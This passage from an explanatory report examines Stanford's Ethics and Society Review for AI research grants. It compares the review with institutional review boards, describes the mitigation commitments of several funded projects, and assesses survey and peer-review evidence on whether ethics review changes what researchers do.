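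The face project, in which researchers train a model on a million public photographs, would probably not need review by a university board but would need it under the broader reading. The toxicity project might still not need review unless the company also counted the people whom a poison could harm as human subjects. "Human subject" would then mean little more than "person at risk", and requiring a review of risk directly would be clearer.

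Other companies have also experimented with boards. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* quotes the bioethicist Phoebe Friesen, who observed that firms such as Facebook and Google's DeepMind were copying some features of university boards and leaving out others. Many of the new boards could only advise and worked out of public view. Friesen and her colleagues recommended that boards have clear authority to approve or refuse research and make their decisions transparently. Without that transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether giving a board a wider remit changes the company's research.

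### Expertise and workload

The Stanford editorial describes American boards as overburdened and short of resources. It adds that many members lack adequate training and that some do not know the regulations well. According to the editorial, boards are also poorly equipped to foresee later consequences or to deal with the university-company partnerships common in AI.

Boards could acquire some of the missing expertise. Rothstein and colleagues note that South Korea requires every board to include at least one person with enough experience and knowledge to evaluate "social and ethical validity". Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that boards could recruit computer scientists on their own campuses, at least for particular studies. Boards would also need social scientists, because a computer scientist may recognize biased data but be unable to predict how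 hospitals or police forces will use a model. The ESR needs the same mix of people, so a shortage of experts is a reason to prefer it only if professors are more willing to advise colleagues than to serve on a board.

The extra work would depend on how many studies needed the wider review. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that this review may be feasible for the large central boards that increasingly review big health data projects. A central board would see many similar studies and could treat them consistently, whereas a small college's board might see only one a year. However, the central board would know less about the places where the research happens.

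Experience abroad gives the idea some support. In Rothstein's comparison of 22 countries, the experts from 13 said that ethics committees should assess the effects of research on society, and often added that the committees already did so. But several of these countries have independent committees with public staff and members from many disciplines, while most American boards belong to the institutions whose research they review. The same committee might be harder to trust with a wider role if its own institution stood to lose a large grant.

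### Legal authority

The reader who commented on Hurley's article suggested a way around the long-range-effects clause. Boards must weigh the importance of the expected knowledge, and the reader argued that this importance could be negative if people are likely to lose benefits or go to prison as a result.

Hausman reads the same words differently, arguing that the regulation refers to the importance of knowledge, not its benefits, and that dangerous knowledge can be very important. His reading seems better, because otherwise a board could take effects that the clause excludes from the risks and subtract them from the importance of the knowledge instead.

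A mandatory wider remit would therefore need new legislation or regulations, as Rothstein and colleagues conclude. This looks unlikely in the near future, since HHS is considering wider exemptions for low-risk research. One alternative that institutions could adopt without a change in the law is to place social scientists, lawyers and philosophers alongside a research team from the start, so they can raise problems before publication. Experts from 21 of the 22 countries thought this would be useful, but those from nine countries expected researchers to object, and those from another nine were unsure how they would react.

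### The power of communities

A wider remit would let a board make judgments about a community without giving the community any power. At the OHRP workshop, Daniel Nelson, a former research-protection official at the Environmental Protection Agency, described a case based on that of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. In the case, researchers collected genetic samples from some members of an isolated population of a few hundred people, and later studies of the samples produced results that could stigmatize the whole population. The donors could consent only for themselves. If a board had weighed the risk to the group, it would still have been deciding on the group's behalf.

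Some countries' rules address this problem. Nigeria's emphasize community involvement and ways to share the benefits of research with the people studied, and Australia's highlight the societal effects of research involving Indigenous peoples. Even so, a community that is consulted may have no power to stop a study. A right of refusal would give it that power, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the community and what happens when its members disagree. A tribe with its own government can answer these questions more easily than gay men or people with dark skin, who are scattered across many countries. The ESR does not solve the problem either, because its panelists are faculty members.

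### Research that never reaches a board

Even an expert, well-funded board with full legal authority can review only the projects that come before it. Jackson gave the example of a widely used algorithm that helped hospitals identify patients with complex health needs but underestimated the future needs of Black patients. Hospitals used it to manage care, which did not count as research, so no board oversaw it.

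Some research also escapes review despite obvious risks to people. Nelson described a professor who wrote to 200 leading restaurants and falsely claimed that a diner had suffered severe food poisoning, to see how the managers would respond. Restaurant workers could have lost their jobs because of the letters, but Nelson listed the study among those that boards would not ordinarily treat as human-subjects research.

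Friesen and her colleagues would base review on risk and uncertainty instead of on whether a project counts as research. This could bring the hospital algorithm under review, and perhaps the toxicity project. But it would require new regulations, and someone would have to screen a very large number of projects to find the risky ones.

Chapman and colleagues discuss more modest changes to how boards assess studies and how researchers obtain consent. These changes would not help where no board reviews the research and there is nobody to ask for consent.

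## How does Stanford's grant-conditioned review work?

A grant application triggers the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) whether or not the research has human subjects, so the ESR can cover AI projects that no board reviews. The toxicity project, for example, is outside the boards' scope, but its researchers would have to write an ESR statement if they worked at Stanford and applied for a grant from the university's AI institute, HAI.

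### From the proposal to the money

In the first year, HAI attached the review to two competitions, one for large grants to a few teams and the other for smaller seed grants to many. Applicants to either had to submit an ESR statement of at least a page with their proposal. In the version that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2021, the statement has two parts. Applicants first describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then set out general principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and describe the design decisions that apply those principles to their own project.

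Suppose the researchers on the face project, whose model estimates age and mood from photographs, name the risk that it will misread people with dark skin. Their principle might be that nobody should publish such a model without testing it on each group separately. The principle is included because other people may copy the work. Their design decision might be to collect 500 test photographs of people with dark skin and report the results in the paper. This is a mitigation commitment, specific enough for someone to check later whether the researchers kept it. Bernstein and colleagues say they added the design decision because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

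HAI reviews the proposals for merit in its usual way and forwards only those it would like to fund to the panel. In the first year, the panelists came from nine departments, ranging from computer science and medicine to anthropology and philosophy. At least two panelists read each proposal, one representing its general field, such as engineering, and another bringing a different perspective. They comment on the risks, whether the researchers have found ways to reduce them, and whether the research design includes those measures. Each also scores the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The chairs use these scores to decide which projects need discussion, and the researchers never see them.

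The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult projects. Its members have disagreed about how readily they should recommend rejection, and about whether a flaw in a study's methods counts as an ethical problem. In sociology, for example, it may count, because wrong conclusions can influence public policy. By the end of the meeting, the chairs and panelists decide which projects to recommend immediately and which teams must first reply to the panel's written comments. Every team receives the comments, even if it doesn't have to reply.

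Most further discussion happens by email. A chair passes the researchers' reply to the panelists who read the proposal, then writes back with their view and the chair's own assessment. If the two sides are not getting closer to agreement, they arrange a meeting. The first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle all later contact, because the panelists are reviewing their own colleagues. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this stage takes one to two weeks, and the researchers add their replies and any new commitments to the original statement. The ESR then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money.

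HAI makes the final decision. The ESR can recommend against a grant, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a last resort after long discussion has failed. Under the instructions in Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*, HAI's executive leadership decides any case in which the panel and the researchers cannot agree, and later instructions keep this rule. Researchers must complete the review to receive their money, but HAI could therefore still pay a team that had failed to satisfy the panel.

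No such case arose in the first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It required replies from all six large-grant teams and from ten of the seed-grant teams, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

### How the process differs from a board's

| | Institutional review board | Ethics and Society Review |
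|---|---|---|
| Object | Risks to human subjects | Risks to society, to groups within it and to the world |
| Trigger | Non-exempt human-subjects research under the Common Rule or the institution's own policy | An application to a participating grant program |
| Timing | Before the research on people begins | After the merit review and before the funder releases the grant |
| Possible outcomes | Approval, a request for changes or, rarely, rejection | A recommendation to fund, a request for a reply or a meeting or, rarely, a recommendation against funding |
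| Final decision | The board can refuse approval | The funder decides |
| Renewal | Researchers need approval for changes, and a protocol may expire after a fixed period, such as three years | The designers planned a check with each annual grant report |

The organizers have tried to keep the two reviews from overlapping. Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a later set of instructions, tells applicants to leave out anything an IRB should consider. It assigns risks that arise during the research to the IRB and risks that arise afterward to the ESR.

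This division is easy to apply, but it leaves out harm during a study to people who are not subjects, such as the teacher in a tutoring trial. An ESR panelist could still raise such harm, but the instructions give applicants little reason to mention it.

### Why the designers chose money

Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but researchers often need funding. Bernstein and colleagues saw the grant application as one of the few moments when a university can influence such work. It also comes earlier than the ethics discussions that some AI conferences ask for when authors submit a paper. By then, the authors have usually chosen their data and built the system. A team that has already trained a model on a million photographs can add a paragraph about who is missing from them, but may be unable to start again.

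Even a review at the grant stage can come too late. One researcher told the ESR's evaluators that the panel's comments might have changed the project, but they were about data collection the team had already finished.

The other reason for tying the review to funding was to reach researchers who would not volunteer. Companies and universities have tried checklists, product reviews and drop-in advice sessions, but these mostly attract people who already care about the problem, which Stanford HAI calls self-selection bias. When a grant depends on the review, applicants who think ethics is a waste of time also have to write the statement.

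The arrangement also required HAI, as the funder, to let outsiders influence its choice of grants, allow extra time for their work, and let the panel approach applicants who had not yet heard officially that they were likely to win. HAI was willing to do this. James Landay, its associate director, says in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021) that the institute already wanted researchers to consider social effects early, but could only tell them it was important.

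Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar review to something else its researchers need, such as permission to hire staff or interns.

### Stanford's earlier voluntary service

Stanford had already tried a voluntary approach. In 2005 its Center for Biomedical Ethics started the Benchside Ethics Consultation Service, which advised scientists who asked for help but had no power to approve or stop research. The name refers to the laboratory bench, and Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Benchside Ethics Consultation Service* compares the service to the bedside consultations in which ethicists help doctors and patients with hard decisions. It helped seven research groups in its first six months, according to BioEdge's *Stanford trials “dial an ethicist” service for scientists*. David Magnus, who later helped found the ESR, was also involved.

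A survey connected with the service suggests why a voluntary scheme might miss much of the research that the ESR is concerned with. McCormick, Boyce and Cho (2009), in *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications*, reported the answers of 856 researchers at seven American universities. About half thought that researchers at their institution would find a consultation service at least moderately useful, but only a little over a third thought they would find it that useful themselves. More than half did not expect their current or planned research to raise any ethical or societal question.

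Of the researchers who worked with human subjects or data about them, 51 percent thought the service would be at least moderately useful to them personally, compared with 32 percent of the others. The researchers least likely to ask for advice were therefore also those whose work was least likely to go before a board. However, the survey covered biomedical scientists in 2006, and AI researchers today may be more aware of the possible harm.

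Junior researchers may also avoid ethics consultations because asking for one could cause trouble with collaborators or the boss, as one postdoctoral researcher told McCormick and colleagues. A compulsory statement may reduce this problem, since nobody on the team has to propose an ethics review.

Services of this kind have since spread, but they remain small. *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services* (Taylor, Porter and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 43 of them in the United States and Canada. Almost two thirds had completed fewer than ten consultations in the previous year, while the ESR handled 41 proposals in its first year. These counts don't measure the quality of the advice. Scientists who ask for help presumably intend to use it, and they can ask at any stage of a project, whereas the ESR's compulsory review happens once, at a time that suits the funder.

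### What four teams promised

Researchers can promise only what they will do themselves, so a mitigation commitment is likely to work better against a defect in their own system than against its misuse by others. Four of the projects that went through the ESR illustrate this.

#### The tutoring systems

Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology applied for one of the larger grants to develop AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the data would come from students of diverse backgrounds. It also asked how the researchers would keep the system from neglecting students likely to drop out.

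On jobs, the team cited research that put teaching among the occupations least at risk from AI, and promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. On data, it put a specialist in inclusive education in charge and promised to test whether the system worked for different groups. On the last question, it said that finding an answer was one of the aims of the research, and promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers.

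The promise to test the system on different groups seems the most valuable, because the researchers control the tests and bad results could reveal the problem before any school adopts the tutor. The promise to consult experts is less definite, because the team did not say what it would do if the system favored students who were likely to stay anyway. The promise about teachers is the most limited, because the researchers could not stop a school district from saving money by putting a cheaper assistant in the room or increasing class sizes. The research they cited on teachers' jobs also predates today's AI tutors and chatbots, so it is weak evidence now.

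#### The satellite and aerial data models

The second team, from earth system science and computer science, won a seed grant to develop models for remote sensing (gathering information about the earth from a distance, usually by satellite or aircraft). The researchers warned of surveillance by authoritarian states and said the models might perform worse in some parts of the world than others.

To deal with uneven performance, they promised to test the models worldwide, particularly in Africa, because similar work had concentrated on America. This directly addresses the risk, since the team can measure differences in performance and try to reduce them. To deal with surveillance, they promised to work only on sustainability applications. That restrains the team but not anyone who later obtains the models or reproduces them from a published paper.

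The panelists saw this weakness and commented that merely naming the possibility of malicious use was ineffective. They suggested that the team find out how people in each area were already being monitored and how the new models might change this. But they did not require a reply, so the team never had to commit to doing it. The review probably did more to address uneven performance than surveillance, although surveillance could do more harm.

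#### The workplace stress sensor

Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering proposed a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. They knew that oppressive employers or governments might use it to monitor people, but in their statement they wrote only that they would take privacy and user control seriously. The panel asked which design features would reduce the risk. One panelist also referred them to earlier work on giving participants their own stress data.

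After a meeting with one of the chairs, the team explained how it would protect the data, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. It then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy protections in the design and why they mattered. The ESR considered this promise and the discussions appropriate to the level of risk and recommended the grant.

Such papers might persuade other engineers to build in similar protections, but they would do little to stop an employer who wanted to identify stressed workers and could buy a sensor without those protections. The panel could have asked for a stronger commitment, such as a design that showed readings only to the wearer, though a manufacturer could change that too.

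Researchers do sometimes act on advice to speak publicly about privacy. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, led another first-year project, on buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being. The panel had similar worries about employers. She told Stanford HAI that the reviewers suggested she become an advocate for ethics in her work, and that she used her next talk to argue for research that preserves privacy. Her team also began to consider new ways to combine and anonymize its data.

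#### The toxicity-prediction tool

The team that proposed to predict the toxicity of new chemicals faced a harder problem, because misuse was the main risk. Its first commitment, to publicize the tool's proper uses, would not deter anyone with bad intentions. Its second, to monitor how people used the tool, might work if they had to run it on the researchers' computers, but much less well if they could download it.

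After the panel asked for more, the team found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. The ESR had no ready answer either. Magnus says in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers were asking how to reduce the potential for misuse and "had no idea of what to do".

In response, a group that included Magnus and the bioethics fellow Artem Trotsyuk developed a framework for preventing misuse of AI in drug discovery, artificial datasets and the passive monitoring of patients. The group recommended measures such as restricting access to models, auditing the data behind them and setting procedures for stopping a project when the risks outweigh the benefits. These measures go further than a promise to publicize proper uses because they can limit how other people use a model.

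*Nature Machine Intelligence* did not publish the framework until November 2024. Two Stanford chemists, Shankar and Zare (2022), had called for action against this kind of misuse in March 2022, in *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials*. A team with a one-year grant from early 2022 would have finished its work well before the framework appeared. The case shows that the ESR can recognize a serious risk, and even start research on how to reduce it, without being able to tell the applicants in time what to do.

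### What has changed since 2020

The review was first called the Ethics Review Board, and HAI described it as provisional. The 2020 instructions gave applicants one brief example, a healthcare algorithm biased against Black people. After the first year, researchers asked for more guidance, and the organizers rewrote the instructions.

By the time the ESR had worked on more than 70 proposals, applicants gave a description, a principle and a design commitment for each risk. They also received a table of common risks with sample answers. For instance, if a sensor might help governments or employers spy on people, the researchers could design it to keep all the data on the user's own device. They could also use the "bully pulpit" of a Stanford position to promote this design in papers and talks, much as the stress-sensor team had promised to do. Another sample commitment, to design educational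 software that needs a teacher's input, resembles the one from the tutoring project.

Researchers can learn from such samples about risks they had overlooked, as the toxicity team did. But applicants can also copy weak commitments from them, such as the promise to give talks about privacy, with the organizers' apparent approval.

The organizers have also tried to make the panel act more like a coach and less like a group of reviewers. In 2020, applicants could expect written comments and a request to reply or revise. The later instructions offer a conversation as an alternative. By November 2024, applicants also had to consider questions such as whose interests their project excluded and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned. By then, the ESR's staff were classifying the risks and mitigation strategies in every proposal, along with the panelists' comments, to identify the most common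 problems.

The ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals by that date, or roughly 35 a year since the pilot began in spring 2020, slightly fewer than the 41 in the first year. Larger grants must account for most of the $67 million involved, because 160 seed grants at the current limit of $75,000 would total only $12 million. The ESR has lasted, but it has not yet faced the problem of scale that worried Magnus. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, which would roughly halve the number that needed faculty review.

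### Where the review stands in 2026

HAI still requires the statement for its seed grants, as it did in its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*. Its 2026 call lists the ESR's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria, with others such as novelty and the team's credentials. HAI may therefore now weigh ethical concerns against a project's other merits, whereas in the original design the ethics review was a separate step after the merit decision. The call does not specify how much weight the recommendations carry.

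It is less clear how the ESR applies to the larger grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* offered six to eight teams up to $500,000 each for the first year, and the chance of up to $2 million more over the next two. The call includes a question about "risks and payoffs", but neither this question nor the selection criteria mention the ESR, and the call sets out the requirements for full proposals separately. In the ESR's first year, the applicants behind every large proposal had to reply to the panel.

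Follow-up also seems weaker than the designers intended. In 2021 they were arranging for researchers to report each year on any changes that affected their ESR statement. Seed grant winners in 2026 must instead submit a final report on their findings, impact, plans and publications thirty days after the project ends. The call does not require them to report whether they kept their mitigation commitments, and a report at that stage would come too late to change a one-year project.

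The Hoffman-Yee grants give HAI a better opportunity to check whether teams keep their commitments, because winning teams must submit a progress report and compete again for their second and third years of funding. HAI could check then, while it still has money to withhold, but it does not say in its published call that it will.

HAI is also the only partner named on the ESR's website. In 2021, people working on elections, bioengineering and sustainability at Stanford were interested in the review. *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), from the Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, reported that other Stanford programs and schools were exploring it. The Stanford Daily found that some researchers had asked the ESR to look at projects outside the grant process, and that students in a course on designing AI had taken part in a mock review. None of these examples makes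 funding depend on the result of a review.

The Hub said that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using the ESR as a model. It also said that the European Commission's ethics service was among the organizations working with Stanford to learn about the process. The Commission already had that service, so its interest is not evidence that it copied the ESR. Neither the Hub nor the ESR's website names another university that withholds grants until researchers complete the same kind of review.

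## Does the review change what researchers do?

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from the ESR's first year, when Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers who had recently gone through it. More than half of survey respondents thought the review had influenced their research design, but only a quarter of interviewees could name a concrete change. The interviews ended in February 2021, when several projects had barely begun, so they could not show whether researchers kept their promises.

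### The survey

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, but not those on the six larger grants. Researchers from 23 projects answered, a response rate of 66 percent. Of these respondents, 58 percent said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit to it again.

The journal version, *Ethics and Society Review* by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), gives the same percentages with 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how far a result might be off because the sample is small. The interval is 37 to 77 percent for influence on design and 87 to 100 percent for willingness to submit again. These numbers fit 15 of 26 respondents reporting an influence, so a few projects probably had more than one respondent.

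The intervals do not account for the 12 projects that did not answer. Suppose the review influenced 13 of the 23 that did. The share among all 35 would then be between 37 percent, if it influenced none of the other 12, and 71 percent, if it influenced all of them. Researchers who found the review pointless may have been less likely to answer a survey about it, so the lower end of this range seems more likely than the upper.

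Bernstein told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that he had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised that everyone was willing to return. But all the respondents came from projects that HAI wanted to fund and the ESR eventually supported. The survey excluded applicants whom HAI turned down on merit, who had also written a statement but received no funding. Among respondents who did not have to reply to the panel, 37 percent would submit again only if required. All of those who did reply said they would submit again voluntarily, which is some evidence that the longer process did not put people off. Willingness to repeat the review shows that researchers find it tolerable, but it does not show that the review changes their research.

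Seventy-three percent of respondents, including everyone who had to reply to the panel, also agreed that the ESR made public criticism of their project less likely. However, a team can sometimes avoid criticism by describing its work more carefully, without making the work any safer.

### What the researchers said they had changed

Interviewers from outside the ESR's and HAI's faculty then spoke to 16 researchers from 15 of the projects, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Four of the 16 could point to something concrete they had changed. One had altered how the team worked with local experts, and another had changed the project's approach to privacy and dual use. Bernstein and colleagues describe the other two changes as significant, and say that one researcher changed the project's guiding question. But this researcher, an engineer, said that the team "might flip our whole research approach to being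 about privacy", which suggests that the team had not yet decided.

Another six interviewees were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design, and one had received the panel's advice too late to use it. These answers help explain why the survey gave a higher figure than the interviews. A researcher who had thought harder about a risk could reasonably report an influence in the survey, even if the research plan had not changed yet.

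Writing the statement itself seems to have affected researchers. One engineer said a team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. A psychologist learned about the ethical implications of a project's AI work by discussing the statement with a colleague. Eight interviewees said the process raised issues new to them, and six others said it made them think further about issues they already had in mind. This may be why so many respondents reported an influence even though only ten of the 35 teams had to reply to the panel.

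Interviewees were more divided about the panel's comments. Four considered them the most helpful part of the process, and three others said the same of revising their statement in response. But some complained that the panel listed concerns without saying how serious they were. A medical researcher wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks, and did not get it. An engineer whose team had replied more than once called the last round "a little bit like busy work", because the questions were never going to change the research.

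A review can also be right to change nothing. The panel asked one team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living close to an ice sheet does not expose a community to more sea level change, and the panelists accepted this. An evaluation that counted changes would score this exchange as a failure, though it was probably the correct result.

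Researchers might take the panel more seriously if it could refuse them money. Eleven interviewees agreed to some degree that it should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but five of them strongly preferred that it discuss the problem with the team first. Engineers were more hesitant about giving it this power. At least one panelist had wanted to veto several projects, so the ESR's support for all 41 proposals does not mean that every panelist found them all acceptable.

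### Limits of the evaluation

The evaluation relies on researchers' own accounts. Nobody compared their research plans from before and after the review, or compared them with similar grant winners who had not gone through it. Suppose a team decides, after the ESR, to test its diagnostic model separately on patients with dark skin. The team itself may not know whether it made that decision because of the panel or because medical journals had begun to ask for such tests.

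Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe their analysis as exploratory. They had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review. A few interviewees said they had chosen this grant program partly because of the ESR, so the sample probably included people who were unusually interested in ethics. This could bias the result in either direction, because such people might be generous about the review but might also have had less to learn from it.

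The scheme's designers also evaluated it. As precautions, outsiders conducted the interviews and promised not to attach names to quotations, and one co-author, a dean with authority over some of the researchers and panelists, did not analyze the data. But interviewees knew that HAI's executive committee would receive a report, and many might want another grant from HAI, so they had little reason to be harsh.

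Bernstein told the School of Humanities and Sciences that the process had benefited the design of half the projects, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Respondents reported an influence on their design, and they answered for only 23 of the 35 projects. The survey could not establish whether that influence made the research better.

### Which risks came up

The proposals provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory or politeness. One author sorted the risks in all 35 seed-grant statements and in the panelists' comments into 14 themes. A second author independently sorted a sample, and the two almost always agreed. The table shows the eight most common themes. The panel's column includes only issues that the researchers had not raised.

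| Theme | Proposals in which researchers named it | Proposals in which the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor representation in data, among participants or among intended users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Lack of diverse perspectives in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
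| Privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Malfunction or user error | 2 | 4 |

Researchers were better at noticing who was missing from their data than at working out who might suffer as a result. Of the six most common themes, harm to particular groups was the only one that panelists added more often than researchers named it, even though the ESR's prompt has a heading for groups within society. Part of the difference may come from how the issues were sorted. If a team mentioned that its face recognition system made mistakes, but not that it made more of them for some groups, this was counted as error and not as group harm.

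Panelists raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects. This is the best evidence that the review adds something, because it shows that experts from other fields could see risks the applicants had left out. But on 18 of these 26 projects, the panel did not require a reply, so the researchers received the comment along with their recommendation for funding and could ignore it. The panel was also better at finding problems than at solving them. It offered specific ways to reduce a risk on only six projects, referred researchers to earlier work on four and suggested a possible collaborator on two.

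In November 2024, Stanford HAI published new figures on the risks that arose in the proposals reviewed since 2020:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
| User error | 23% |

These percentages don't establish a rise since 2020. The categories are different, and by 2024 applicants had a table of common risks to consult. More of them may have mentioned misuse only because the instructions prompted them to.

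### Why a count of risks does not measure prevented harm

Raising a risk prevents harm only if the risk is real, the researchers change something because of it, and the change works. If the danger comes from other people, they must also be unable to get the same result elsewhere. The ESR's figures cover only the beginning of this process. The toxicity-prediction tool, for example, would count as a project with a known risk of misuse, even though neither its researchers nor the panel had an adequate way to reduce that risk at the time.

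A count can even move in the wrong direction. If researchers learned from the ESR to remove the most obvious risks before they applied, panelists would find fewer problems, and the review would look less useful. If applicants copied risks from the sample table, the count would rise without any benefit. A count also doesn't distinguish large risks from small ones. In the total for misuse, a face recognition system that might help a government find dissidents counts the same as a tutoring program that pupils might use to cheat.

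Counts are still useful for running the review. If 61 percent of projects raise the possibility of misuse, the panel needs members who understand it. Stanford HAI says that misuse is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the laboratory, so a high figure may also mean that the review can achieve less.

### How well researchers foresee harm

The ESR relies on researchers being able to identify many of the risks in their own work if asked. There is good evidence that they seldom do so unprompted. In *That's important, but*, Do, Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 researchers across computer science, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards speed and publication. A compulsory statement provides a formal process but does not change what the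 culture rewards.

Researchers may also regard their work's effects on society as somebody else's responsibility. For *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* (2021), Samuel, Chubb and Derrick interviewed 18 people in Britain and Canada who used AI to study population health. When asked about the ethics of their own research, they talked mainly, and sometimes only, about privacy, data storage and permission to use data. One had no serious ethical concerns because the data were anonymous. Just over half mentioned bias in data. They knew that AI could affect society in other ways, but treated this as separate from research ethics. Both studies are small, and the people who volunteered for the second may have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

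Researchers who are asked about the social risks of their work do not always discuss them. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe an earlier experiment in which a British research council required applicants for nanoscience grants to list the risks of their work, on a form that specifically mentioned environmental, health and societal impacts. Very few applicants discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

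Stanford's applicants did better. Ten of the 35 named dual use and ten named harm to society. The fields and dates differ too much for a close comparison, but the ESR's more detailed prompt may have helped. The applicants also asked for more examples and more specific questions, much as the nanoscientists had asked for guidance. The British result suggests that a form alone is not enough, which supports the ESR's decision to use a panel from several disciplines.

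None of this research tests whether predictions come true. A researcher or a panel of experts may list five plausible harms and miss the one that occurs. Stanford could now test this with the ESR statements from 2020, by tracing what became of those projects and comparing the risks that researchers and panelists named with the problems that arose.

### What authors do after a reviewer raises an ethical concern

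Better evidence on researchers' behavior comes from ethics review just before publication. At some AI conferences, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems, and the authors can reply before the conference decides whether to accept it. These conferences can force changes. Prunkl and colleagues report that in 2020, ethics advisers at the NeurIPS conference examined 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their discussion of social impact or removed problematic datasets.

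In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happens once a conference loses this power. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes submissions and their reviews even for papers it rejects. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of these papers and confirmed 446 by reading the likely matches. They then compared the flagged part of each original with the same part of the later version.

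| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in the wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| In both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly in procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly in methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

In 83 percent of cases, the authors did not change the methods or procedures that the reviewer had questioned. In the other 17 percent, they made changes such as removing details that identified people, adding safety tests or seeking approval from a review board.

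Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version. Authors had a reason to agree with reviewers who could still raise their scores. After a rejection, authors usually submitted to another conference, where new reviewers might not notice the same problem. The original exchange remained public, but that alone did not hold authors to their concessions.

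The 83 percent figure may overstate how often authors ignored a valid concern, because usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. In six of the 25 review histories, the authors appeared to have a suitable practice in place already. The method also misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be a large effect, and some of the changes it counts may have had nothing to do with the flag. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview and only three agreed, so there is little evidence of the authors' reasons.

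### From rebuttals to promises about a grant

An ESR applicant, like an ICLR author writing a rebuttal, can improve their chances by agreeing with a critic. At Stanford, the pressure to agree is greatest just before HAI releases the money. Once a team has its seed grant, HAI has little left to withhold, and the team does not have to mention its mitigation commitments in its final report. If ICLR authors often drop concessions when nobody can enforce them, some researchers at Stanford probably do too.

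However, there are several reasons to expect a better record at Stanford. The most important is timing, since an ESR applicant can often change a method by editing a plan, while an ICLR author may have to repeat months of work. Nishi and colleagues recommend an earlier ethics review for this reason, though they did not test one.

The two groups also differ in what they got for agreeing. The ICLR authors in the study made concessions but their papers still weren't published there, so they may have felt they owed the reviewers nothing. Researchers who go through the ESR receive their grants and deal with colleagues at their own university whom they may meet again. The ESR panel also exists solely to review ethics, while at ICLR ethics was often a side issue, and in at least one case the reviewer who stressed it gave the paper a higher score than the others did.

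These differences suggest that the rate of broken promises is lower at Stanford than at ICLR, but they don't show how much lower. Even if every team kept its promises, the research itself might not have changed. In the study's terms, the satellite team's promise to test its models in Africa is a change in method. The stress-sensor team promised only a change in wording, to explain its privacy protections in every paper, and could keep that promise without changing its research.

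Even requiring researchers to write about ethics can have little effect. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field often omit ethics statements or write them without considering their own work's possible effects. It criticizes NeurIPS for covering ethics in a long checklist that readers of the papers never see, and suggests that conferences ask for the statement a week before the full paper. This might improve the statements, but a week is too short to redesign an experiment.

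### What a decisive evaluation would measure

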